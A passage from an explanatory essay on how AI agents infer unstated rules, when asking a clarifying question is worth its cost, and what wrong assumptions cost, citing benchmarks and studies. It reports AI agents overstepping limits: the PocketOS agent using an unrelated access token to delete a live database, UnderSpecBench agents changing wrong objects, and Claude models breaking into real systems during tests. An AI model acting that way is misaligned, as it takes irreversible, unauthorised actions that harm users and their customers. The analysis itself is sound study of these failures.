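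Liu and colleagues also gave the models parts of the answer. Naming the relevant attributes helped when a case had to meet every condition (19% to 84% of the stated rules were then equivalent to the real one), but not for the other two types of rule. When the models received every part of the rule, they got it right 81% to 100% of the time, though this is close to a test of copying. Another version of this hint added one wrong level to each attribute. For rules where any one condition was enough, success then fell from at least 81% to at most 38%, even though the examples still ruled out the wrong levels. The models probably gave more weight to the description than to the examples. An agent that does this with a user's slightly inaccurate description will benefit little from the accompanying examples.

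Reasoning step by step didn't reliably help, but training did. The researchers trained a much smaller model on one type of rule, both to state the rule and to label new cases. It then stated 97% of new rules and labelled 98% of new cases correctly, and it did about as well on the two types it hadn't trained on. Training it only to state rules reduced its labelling accuracy to chance. The four larger models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The scores still show that labelling cases well is weak evidence that a model can state the rule correctly.

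When an agent states its assumptions, the user can correct a wrong guess only if the agent reports the rule it is really following. GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96% of the time on the simpler rules, but in *Beyond Prediction*, applying the models' stated rules would have changed about a third of their correct answers. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 wrote its rule and its labels in the same reply, while the other models labelled cases without stating a rule first. An agent that writes down its rule and then follows it will report that rule more faithfully than one that acts first and explains afterwards. Writing the rule first may reduce accuracy, though, since GPT-4's accuracy on the simpler rules fell from 98.7% to 93.4% when it had to do so.

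### When only the examples show the format

Yang and colleagues found that models guess unstated format requirements more often than any other kind, so output format ought to be one of the easier things to pick up from an example. But *When Demonstrations Fail* (Piao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that models that take in both audio and text often miss a format they have only seen demonstrated.

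The researchers tested six models on four tasks: transcribing speech, recognizing a speaker's emotion, recognizing a speaker's gender, and answering general questions about a recording. The answers also had to follow a format, such as all capitals or the structured data format JSON. In the first stage, each model got instructions for the task and the format, along with one to eight worked examples. The second stage removed the format instructions but kept the same examples. The third stage also removed the task instructions.

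On the three tasks that appear in every stage, removing the format instructions lowered every model's compliance. The drop was about 7 percentage points for BLSP-Emo and 29 for DeSTA2.5-Audio, which fell from 99% to 69%. Compliance fell even in models that followed the instructions well, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from nearly 100% to about 81%.

A single example was much less reliable. With one example on all four tasks, compliance without format instructions ranged from 23% to 85%, and for DeSTA2.5-Audio it fell from 98% to 34%. Some of these failures are defensible, because one answer in capitals could be a rule or an accident, and a model that replies in ordinary text may have taken it as an accident. That interpretation is harder to defend when the model has seen eight answers in capitals.

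Removing the task description as well often improved compliance with the format, perhaps because there was less varied text to distract the model. But the examples did little to improve performance on the tasks themselves. To see what two of the models were learning from the examples, the researchers paired each recording with another recording's answer. Compliance with the format and accuracy at recognizing emotions stayed the same, but transcription got worse. For emotions, the models seem to have used the examples mainly as a list of permitted answers. A model can therefore match the format of the examples without learning how they connect a recording to its answer.

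### Finding the rules by trial

In all of these studies, someone other than the model chose the examples. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that Chollet (2026) introduced in March, the agent has to produce its own. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions at each step, but no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal. It can learn what an action does, or what counts as winning, only by trying something and seeing what changes.

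The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it first had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level of every game without using more actions than the baseline.

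When the test launched, people could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored below 1%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, as The Decoder reported, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2, as the highest score so far under the same conditions.

Those scores come from a standard scaffold in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a scaffold that also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. In a run at a different setting, it scored 98.6% and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings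 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same two changes tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol. So some of the early failures happened because the model lost its reasoning after every move and had to keep working out the same rule.

Writing the rules in a form that the agent can test also helps. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold, Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, runs it against the record of past moves, and revises it when a prediction fails. This check would have caught many of GPT-4's wrong rules about wudsy objects. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13% in an ordinary run. The comparison somewhat overstates Schema's benefit, because any game that scored below 80 with Schema got a second attempt with more computation, and the better result counted. GPT-6 Astra did something similar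 without Schema. In one maze game, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving guards, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

The best agents of late 2026 can discover unfamiliar rules when the environment reacts to what they do. ARC Prize notes that its games are tightly bounded, with fixed mechanics and definite goals. A folder of photos gives an agent much less feedback about the rule. If the agent moves a sharp photo from 2019, the computer will carry out the move whether or not the user wanted it, so the agent could move all 400 photos, one at a time, and still not know which rule was right.

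### Knowing that several rules fit

An agent that has considered only "from 2019" makes the same choices as one that has also considered "blurry", except on the 110 photos that fit only one of the two rules. Matching therefore gives an agent no reason to ask. Stating a rule doesn't either, because an agent that can say "photos from 2019" but has considered no other rule won't see an open question. The user might read the stated rule and object, but that relies on the user to catch the problem.

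An agent that knows both rules fit the examples also knows it could ask which one is intended. None of the studies above directly measures whether models can recognize that both rules fit.

| Test | What earns a good score | Ability it measures | Do several rules still fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiBench (Tamkin and colleagues) | The right label; in a small extra test, naming the category | Mostly matching | Yes, until an example separates them |
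| Wudsy objects (Loo and colleagues) | The right labels; a correct stated rule | Matching and stating | Yes, in the early sets |
| Attribute rules (Liu and colleagues) | The right labels; a correct stated rule | Matching and stating | No, by design |
| Audio formats (Piao and colleagues) | The demonstrated format; the right answer | Matching | Probably, after one example |
| ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet) | Finishing levels in few actions | Matching, through trial and error | At first, but the agent can test them |

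AmbiBench came close to measuring whether models recognize ambiguity. When the category was withheld, the honest answer was that the sentence could be either X or Y, but the benchmark marked any reply except one of those letters as wrong. A score of 50% also can't distinguish a model that is equally unsure between the two, and so has reason to ask, from one that is certain every time and wrong half the time.

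Loo and colleagues have some indirect evidence. They fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's answers and compared the probability it gave each object of being wudsy with the share of people who said it was. The two matched closely (R² = 0.85), so the model was generally uncertain about the objects that divided people. When they fine-tuned it on the correct labels instead, it became more accurate but R² fell to 0.58, so training a model to be accurate doesn't necessarily make it uncertain where people are. Even the closer match shows only that the model was uncertain about individual objects, which is possible even if it can't state the two rules behind that uncertainty.

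ARC-AGI-3 may reward this ability indirectly, since an efficient player probably has to keep track of which guesses are still open and choose moves that tell them apart. But the score doesn't distinguish this ability from good planning or memory, and the player has nobody to ask. Tests that let agents ask a user questions are closer to the real situation.

Tamkin and colleagues give an example of what happens when a model lacks this ability or doesn't use it. They asked a model to write commands that create cloud storage for different people. Both worked examples happened to involve Japanese names and a data centre in Japan. The next request was for someone with a name like Margaret Richards, and the examples didn't show whether the storage should stay in Japan or be near where that person seems to come from. The model sometimes kept it in Japan and sometimes moved it, and it moved it much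 more often for typical white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After one more example with a name from the same group, it made almost no mistakes on that group.

Each time, the model wrote only a command, and in a long command with many settings, the user could easily miss the location. Anyone who ran the request several times and compared the results would have seen the disagreement. An agent could do the same before it acts, and if its attempts differ on where to put the storage, it should ask the user.

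## When is a question worth its cost?

An agent that has noticed two possible rules doesn't need to ask which one the user means if both lead to the same action, or if the user can correct a mistake in seconds, because asking would take more effort than it saves. The agent can use decision theory to calculate whether to ask, by comparing how well it expects to do if it acts now with how well it expects to do if it hears the answer first.

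### The value of an answer

Let θ be the rule the user has in mind and b(θ) the probability that the agent gives it. U(θ, a) is the *utility* of action a, meaning how good it is for the user, if θ is right. An agent that acts now should choose the action with the highest average utility over the candidate rules, so the value of acting now is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

Suppose the agent asks a question q instead. Each possible answer y would change its beliefs from b to b_y, by Bayes' rule, and might change which action is best. The agent doesn't know which answer it will get, so it weights each one by its probability:

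V_after(b, q) = Σ P(y | q, b) V(b_y)

The *value of information* is the difference between the two:

VoI(q) = V_after(b, q) − V(b)

If this is greater than the cost of the question, c, the agent should ask. If several questions meet this condition, it should ask the one that does so by the widest margin. Recent papers credit the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966).

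Ignoring the cost of asking, an answer can't lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent can ignore it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates the proof. The beliefs the agent might hold after the answer average out to its current beliefs. For any fixed action, expected utility is a straight-line function of those beliefs. The expected utility of the best action is therefore the highest of several straight lines, which forms a curve that never bends downwards. The average height of such a curve is at least its height at the average point, so the agent can expect to do at least as well with the answer as without it. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and that asking changes only what the agent knows.

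An answer is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the user replied, as is usually the case with "Shall I go ahead?" However, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts authorization among the things an answer can change. If the user says yes to "Shall I delete these?", the agent may learn nothing about the unstated rule but still gain permission it didn't have.

### Moving photos and deleting them

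After one example in the photo folder, the agent gave "from 2019" a probability of 0.625 and "blurry" 0.375. Suppose for now that it has to apply one of these rules to the whole folder. Its best guess is "from 2019", which is wrong with probability 0.375. Suppose also that the user needs one minute to read and answer a question, and that the answer shows which rule is correct.

If a wrong guess takes the user two minutes to undo, guessing loses 0.375 × 2 = 0.75 minutes on average. A question would save those 0.75 minutes but take one minute, so the agent should move the photos from 2019 and state its assumption. Now suppose the user had deleted the first photo instead of moving it, there is no backup, and a wrong guess would be as bad as losing 500 minutes. Guessing then loses the equivalent of 187.5 minutes on average, so the agent should ask.

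More generally, if a wrong guess costs L, the agent should ask when

P(best guess is wrong) > c / L

The threshold is 0.5 for moving the photos and 0.002 for deleting them.

| Task | Cost of a wrong guess | Ask if the chance of error is above | Expected loss after one example | Expected loss after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the photos | 2 minutes | 0.5 | 0.75 minutes: act | 0.05 minutes: act |
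| Delete the photos | 500 minutes | 0.002 | 187.5 minutes: ask | 11.7 minutes: ask |

Three examples make the agent about 98% sure, but the remaining chance of error is more than ten times the threshold for deletion. With five examples, the same calculation gives an expected loss of half a minute, low enough for the agent to go ahead, but that result is unreliable because the calculation leaves out the rule "blurry and from 2019". The folder holds only five such photos, so by then the user would have picked out all of them, and that rule would be the obvious one.

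Moving the photos without asking makes sense only if the agent reports its guess. If it doesn't, a wrong guess could leave the user spending 20 minutes looking for missing photos in the spring. The expected loss is then 7.5 minutes, and the question would have been worth asking.

The calculation also lets the agent rule out some questions quickly. A question can't be worth more than the expected loss from guessing, because an answer can at most remove that loss. If the expected loss is 0.75 minutes and asking takes one minute, the agent can rule out asking before considering how to word the question.

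### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An assistant that offers help unprompted also has to consider whether the user wants it. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) examined this problem in LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and could schedule meetings mentioned in it. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability p that the user wanted scheduling help. LookOut used p to decide whether to open the calendar, ask the user, or do nothing.

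Each option has one utility if the user wants the service and another if they don't, so its expected utility is a straight line:

EU(option) = p × u(option, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(option, not wanted)

The best option is the one whose line is highest at the current p, and the thresholds lie where the lines cross. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0 if the user wants the action and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. The program should then do nothing below p = 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.8, and act above 0.8. If questions annoy the user so much that asking is worth only 0.45, asking is never the best option, and the program should do nothing below 0.5 and act above it.

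The thresholds depend on the circumstances. In Horvitz's examples, unwanted help does more harm when the user is focused on another task, so the program should be more certain before it acts. Users in a hurry lose more if the program does nothing, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let people set the utilities themselves or, more simply, choose the two thresholds. *Proactive Service Agents* extends the method to any number of options and doesn't assume that asking always falls between doing nothing and acting.

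Horvitz also recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, the agent in the photo folder can handle the other four blurry photos from 2019 right away and ask only about the 110 photos that fit just one of the rules.

This changes the arithmetic, because V(b) is the value of the *best* action open to the agent, and a cautious partial job may be better than either guess. Suppose the agent deletes only those four photos, and sorting out the rest would take the user five minutes. Acting now then loses the user five minutes instead of 187.5, so the question is worth five minutes. That is still more time than asking takes, but by a much smaller margin. The agent could also put the photos in the recycle bin, which would reduce a 500-minute loss to a few minutes,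 as long as the user checks the bin before emptying it.

### Choosing what to ask

To tell two rules apart, the agent needs to ask about a case where they give different answers, such as a sharp photo from 2019. Researchers in *programming by example* have long used this idea. Their systems infer a short program from a few examples of what it should do, as Excel's Flash Fill does when it completes a column from the first entries. Often a huge number of programs fit the examples. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, by Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015), describes a system they built that runs the leading candidates on the user's own file, finds the first place where the results differ, and asks which result is right. It might ask whether an author's name should come out as "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". Mayer, Soares and colleagues credit the idea to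 Jha and colleagues, whose 2010 system generated an input for which two candidate programs gave different outputs.

In a study with 29 people, users made significantly fewer errors with these questions than without them, and took no longer. They could also view the candidate programs in plain English, but only 13 did, while 27 used the questions. More than 50 others gave up before finishing, so the results describe the more patient users. The results still suggest that people find it easier to judge a case than to check a description of a rule.

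A case with many parts can also be hard to judge. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about imagined cases. In its example, Alice has blurred every face except her own in one photo, but she happens to be the only person there who is blonde and smiling. The paper's tool, Socrates, describes a photo of Alice with a smiling person who isn't blonde and a blonde person who isn't smiling, and asks who should stay unblurred. It scores each question by the share of candidate programs that even the least helpful answer would rule out, minus a penalty for complexity.

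Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to give the correct output for a specific case. The difference matters a great deal when a mistake would do serious harm. If the user's answers about which photos to delete were right only 64.1% of the time, the agent would still face an expected loss of 179.5 minutes after hearing one, so asking would save eight minutes. If they were right 88.5% of the time, asking would save 130 minutes. The remaining expected loss of 57.5 minutes would also justify a second question to confirm the answer before deleting anything.

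An agent can also choose questions by *information gain*, the expected drop in uncertainty, measured in bits. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) applies this to programming by example and shows that, roughly, the most informative question is the one whose answer the system can least predict. This works well when all mistakes are about equally bad; otherwise, the most informative question may not be the most useful.

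Suppose the agent is copying photos to a new drive and doesn't know two things. The user is equally likely to want them sorted by name or by date, and the wrong order would waste 0.2 minutes. The user probably wants the originals deleted afterwards, but there is a 10% chance that they want to keep them, and a wrong deletion would waste 500 minutes. Asking about the order yields one bit of information and saves 0.1 minutes on average, while asking about the originals yields less than half a bit but saves 50 minutes on average. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) uses a pair of unknowns like this to prove that choosing the most informative option can be arbitrarily bad. For any positive fraction, however small, there is a problem in which the most informative option is worth less than that fraction of the best one.

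Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on 200 ambiguous questions, such as one about a film with several versions. Their method, REVOIR, asks the user for clarification when it expects this to improve its answer. A variant asks to reduce uncertainty. With a small Llama model, REVOIR reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions per conversation. The variant asked up to nine and never reached 0.54, because it kept trying to clarify the user's intention after doing so had stopped improving the answer.

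### Can a language model do the calculation?

The photo example came with its probabilities and costs already filled in. An agent has to get them from somewhere. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate most of them:

- For b(θ), the model receives the conversation and a list of possible intentions, and writes down a probability for each.
- It proposes a handful of questions. For each intention on the list, it predicts how a user with that intention would answer, and combining these predictions with b(θ) gives the probability of each answer.
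- For b_y, it reads the conversation again with an imagined answer added and writes down new probabilities.
- The researchers supply the utilities and the cost per question.

The program then works out the value of each question, asks the best one if it is worth more than it costs, and repeats.

They tested this on four tasks. In a game of 20 Questions, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1. In medical diagnosis, it had to identify one of 15 conditions from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. It also had to predict which of three flights a traveller would prefer, given five earlier choices, and buy products in a simulated shop from requests with details removed. The researchers compared their method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence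 passed a threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold, and used the best ones in the comparison.

Two conversations show how the stakes affect whether to ask another question. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05. In the medical task, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, so a 90% confidence threshold would have ended the conversation there with the wrong diagnosis. The next question still had an estimated value of 0.70, so the value-of-information method continued until question 13, by which time the diagnosis had changed to constipation. In the animal game, the model was only 55% confident of "alpaca" after eight questions, but the method stopped there with the correct answer because the estimated value of another question did not exceed the penalty. The confidence threshold would have continued the game until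 question 17.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points. They use "matched" loosely, since their tables show an alternative ahead in five comparisons, though by 0.26 points or less in three of them. With GPT-4.1 and a low cost per question, for example, the method scored 14.14 on the animal and medical tasks combined, while asking as many questions as the rules allowed scored 14.40. The method's main advantage is that it needed no tuning. The best fixed number of questions and the best threshold changed with the task and the cost, and an agent in actual use can't try nine settings and keep the best one.

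In these tasks, the conversation ends when the agent acts. But users can often correct an agent afterwards, so it can also learn from a wrong action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this case with *simulated users*, language models that play the user. When the simulated users could reject an answer and explain why, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections. It needed 3.6 questions and corrections in total to score 0.57, while the variant that reduces uncertainty needed 6.9 to score 0.58. The same reasoning favours moving the photos and stating the assumption.

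### Where the calculation can go wrong

The model estimates the probabilities itself. Dong and colleagues checked how often its top guess was right and found its confidence reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses. Inaccurate confidence may explain the two clear losses in their tables. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cost of 0.20 per question, the method scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. The method asks only when the estimated gain exceeds the cost, so with accurate estimates it should do worse than never asking only through bad luck. It probably overestimated the value of the answers. *LAVOIR* (2026), which trains a small model to predict the value of a question directly, caps its predictions at what a well-calibrated model could still gain.

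How accurate the agent's estimate of its chance of error must be depends on the threshold for asking. When moving photos, the agent needs to know only whether that chance is above or below 50%, so estimates of 30% and 45% lead to the same decision. When deleting them, it would have to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance, and a language model's stated probability is very unlikely to be that precise. An agent shouldn't rely on it to skip the question before an irreversible deletion.

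The utilities are harder to find than the probabilities, since nobody tells an agent that a lost photo is worth 500 minutes. Dong and colleagues set the rewards of 1 and 10 by hand. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a model score how well each answer would suit each possible intention, and let users say how many words they were willing to read and write. A rough figure will often do. With a 0.375 chance of error and a one-minute question, asking is worthwhile if a mistake would take more than about 2.7 minutes to fix. The agent only has to judge whether a mistake would exceed that threshold, and it can usually tell a move, which can be undone, from a permanent deletion. Dong and colleagues also simplify by giving every question the same penalty, although a fifth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first.

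Their method also allows only questions with a fixed set of answers, because it has to sum over all of them. A user who is asked "What are you sorting these for?" might mention a rule that the agent had never considered. "Only the blurry ones?" is less likely to prompt that. REVOIR does handle open questions, by simulating one reply for each of five possible intentions, but those intentions are ones the model has already generated. It therefore can't account for the value of an open question that reveals something unexpected. Socrates has the same limitation. It found the right program in all 157 of its test tasks when it received correct answers, but the researchers had ensured that the right program was always among the candidates.

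Finally, both methods look only one question ahead, so they can miss cases where two questions are worth asking together but neither is worth asking alone. Suppose an agent finds a large old archive on a full disk. Deleting it would save the user 20 minutes if a complete backup exists and lose them 500 if not, so the agent should delete it only if it is more than 96% sure. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a backup exists and, if so, a 50% chance that it is complete. Asking only "Is there a backup?" has no value, because even after a yes, the agent would be too unsure to delete the archive, so a method that looks one question ahead never asks. But if the agent asks that and then, after a yes, whether the backup is complete, it can expect to save the user five minutes and spend one and a half on the questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in REVOIR, and the amount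 of computation grows quickly as a method looks further ahead. In this case, the agent could avoid the problem by asking, "Is there a complete backup?"

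## What does a confidently wrong assumption cost?

On 24 April 2026 (the date on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page), a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was working on a test copy of the system and assumed the deletion would affect only that copy.

### The PocketOS deletion

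PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the company's *staging environment*, where developers test changes before releasing them to *production*, the system customers use. Partway through, it found that some login credentials didn't match.

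The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It looked for an access token, a key that lets software send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the production data with one command, in nine seconds.

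Crane doesn't quote the original request, but nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When he asked it to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging. It hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. A model's explanation of its past behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, because the model can write an equally fluent account of reasoning that never happened. Still, the agent could have made both checks without changing anything.

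She and her colleagues propose a test that helps locate the mistake. For each part of an action, they look for support in the user's request, the tool documentation, or the results of earlier steps. By the agent's own account, it had no support for its belief that the volume belonged only to staging.

The agent's reply also quoted some of its rules, including one never to guess. Another prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly requested them. The agent deleted a storage volume, which isn't a git command, so a literal reading of the second rule would allow it. A developer would understand that the rule's purpose covers the volume too, just as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's mover understands that he shouldn't break the vase.

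The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Railway had stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

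Even if the only loss had been 30 hours of one person's time, a one-minute question would have been worth asking unless the agent was more than 99.94% sure its assumption was right. That figure leaves out the rental firms and their customers, who suffered much of the harm and had no chance to answer a question.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within about 30 minutes once its chief executive was in touch with Crane, who announced the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. The lasting damage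 was therefore much smaller than Crane first feared, but the agent had no reason to count on backups that even Crane didn't know existed.

An agent can also guess wrongly about whether an action can be undone. At the time, anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. An agent that had read about the 48 hours might have concluded that its mistake would be easy to reverse. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

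Crane blames Cursor and Railway more than he blames the model. The guess would have done far less harm if the token had been limited to domains, or if Railway had required confirmation. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. An agent usually can't tell how many such protections are in place when it guesses.

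### How often do agents guess like this?

Ji and colleagues, who cite the PocketOS incident, published UnderSpecBench in July 2026 to measure how often coding agents act on the wrong thing or do more than the user wanted. Its 69 families of tasks come from the everyday work of building, releasing and running software, such as deleting an old branch of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The researchers based each family on a known security flaw, the documented behaviour of a tool or a documented incident, such as the accidental deletion of a production database at the software company GitLab in 2017.

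Each family has 32 wordings, which makes 2,208 prompts. The researchers wrote the clearest wording by hand and produced the other 31 by swapping phrases in and out, so that they could vary three things independently:

| What varies | Levels | At one end | At the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of intent | 4 | The request states the action in full | The request gives little context and hints that the system is live |
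| Certainty of target | 4 | The request names one unique object | The request says something like "the old one", which fits several objects |
| Reach of the damage | 2 | The action affects a contained, low-impact system | The action affects a shared or live system, where a mistake spreads and is permanent |

The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same across all 32 wordings. If an agent acts correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another, the difference can't be due to the difficulty of the task, though it could still be due to chance.

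A program scores each run by comparing the system before and after. It checks whether the agent performed the intended action, whether it changed the wrong object, and whether it used a broader command on the right object than the task required. A run is a *safe success* if the agent did what the user intended and made neither of these two errors, and an *overstep* if it made at least one of them. An agent that deletes the right branch and one other has therefore overstepped, even though the user got what they asked for.

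The researchers tested five combinations of three models and three scaffolds. They ran every task in a sealed container and switched off the confirmations that normally let a person approve each command.

| Scaffold and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstep | Oversteps as a share of runs that acted | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
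| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

In the abstract, Ji and colleagues write that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary. That range covers only the runs in which the agent acted, as they make clear later in the paper. As a share of all runs, the figure is 27.0% to 46.3%. Both are useful. The lower range describes how often a request from this test led to an overstep, and the higher one describes how far a user could trust an agent that had gone ahead. (The paper also has a column for runs in which the agent did nothing relevant. It can't be right as defined, because for DeepSeek-v4 it brings the total to 121%.)

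DeepSeek-v4 safely completed the most tasks but also overstepped the most, because it acted more often. A test that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

### Unclear targets and high stakes

Agents did the most harm when the target was unclear. When the request named one unique object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest descriptions, only 8.6% of such runs were safe successes, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1%. Yet the share of runs in which agents acted fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from what they could see and acted on it without confirming the choice.

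If a guess has a 91% chance of being wrong, asking a question that settles the matter is worthwhile even if a mistake would be only slightly worse than the interruption. The chance of error may be a little lower, because the benchmark accepts only one action per task and could count a defensible alternative as a mistake. But this probably doesn't explain most of the drop from 67.9% to 8.6%.

Unclear intent did less damage. Safe successes fell from 50.9% of acted runs to 29.4% as the wording became vaguer, probably because an agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what to do with it. But even when the request named a unique object, agents did more than the task required in 31.4% of acted runs.

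These agents took some account of how unclear the request was, but almost none of how much damage they could do. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. By the threshold for asking, they should have acted much less often in the second case.

The warning may have had little effect because only the wording changed. An agent that judged the danger by inspecting the system would have found the same files and services either way, and may have had good reason to ignore the warning. The vaguer levels of intent also hinted at a live system, so the stakes could explain some of the caution agents showed there. Even so, a user who mentions that a system is live probably expects the agent to take more care, and on this evidence the warning wouldn't have helped much.

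The agent was more likely to do too much when its task involved settings that many services share, such as traffic routing, alerts and storage limits. On the two kinds of system with shared settings, it did too much in 60% and 77% of runs, because changing a shared setting to fix one service also affects the others. On the benchmark's other seven kinds, where its job was to change one self-contained object, it did so in 14% to 38% of runs. The 77% is best treated as rough, since the paper's table lists seven task families for that kind of system but its discussion of limitations mentions only three.

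These figures don't predict how often agents cause accidents at work. Almost all the wordings leave something unclear or raise the stakes by design, and ordinary requests are probably clearer on average. A person approving each command would have caught some of the mistakes, although people who see many such prompts tend to approve them out of habit. Working without these confirmations is still realistic, since many users switch them off. All three models are also weaker than the best models of late 2026.

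### When the agents stopped to ask

An agent that didn't act might have asked a question, refused, or described what it would do and then stopped. Ji and colleagues had a language model sort the agents' final messages into these groups, and a person who checked 100 of the labels agreed with 85. Agents refused in at most 2.5% of runs in any combination.

How often an agent asked depended mostly on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs with OpenCode and 44.5% with Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked. The scaffold mattered too. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, but in only 10.5% with OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run that changed nothing. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit tool, but they didn't test this, and the two scaffolds differ in other ways.

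The extra questions didn't prevent mistakes. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in 32.2% of runs with OpenCode and 32.6% with Codex, while its safe successes fell from 25.3% to 15.5%. The extra questions replaced correct actions and inconclusive stops. The comparison is a little unfair to Codex, because a question earned no credit in the scoring, and in real use an answer might have led to a success. Still, an agent that asks three times as often doesn't necessarily make fewer wrong guesses.

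The agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but vague intent had a less regular effect. With Claude Code, Haiku asked in 30.2% of runs when the intent was clearest, in 63.1% at the third level and in only 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues think this is because a missing target is easy to ask about. The agent can see four old branches and ask which one the user means, but when the whole purpose is vague, it has no list to choose from. High stakes produced few extra questions, perhaps for a similar reason, since an agent can recognize danger without knowing which fact it is missing. An agent that asks only when it can name the missing fact will miss cases like the one at PocketOS, where the useful question was whether a deletion was acceptable at all.

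### Holding on to an assumption

The PocketOS agent made up its own assumption, but an agent can also get one from the people who set its task and keep it even after evidence points against it. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts had told the models that their surroundings were simulated and had no internet access. Anthropic explained in July that this was untrue because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. The prompts also didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack.

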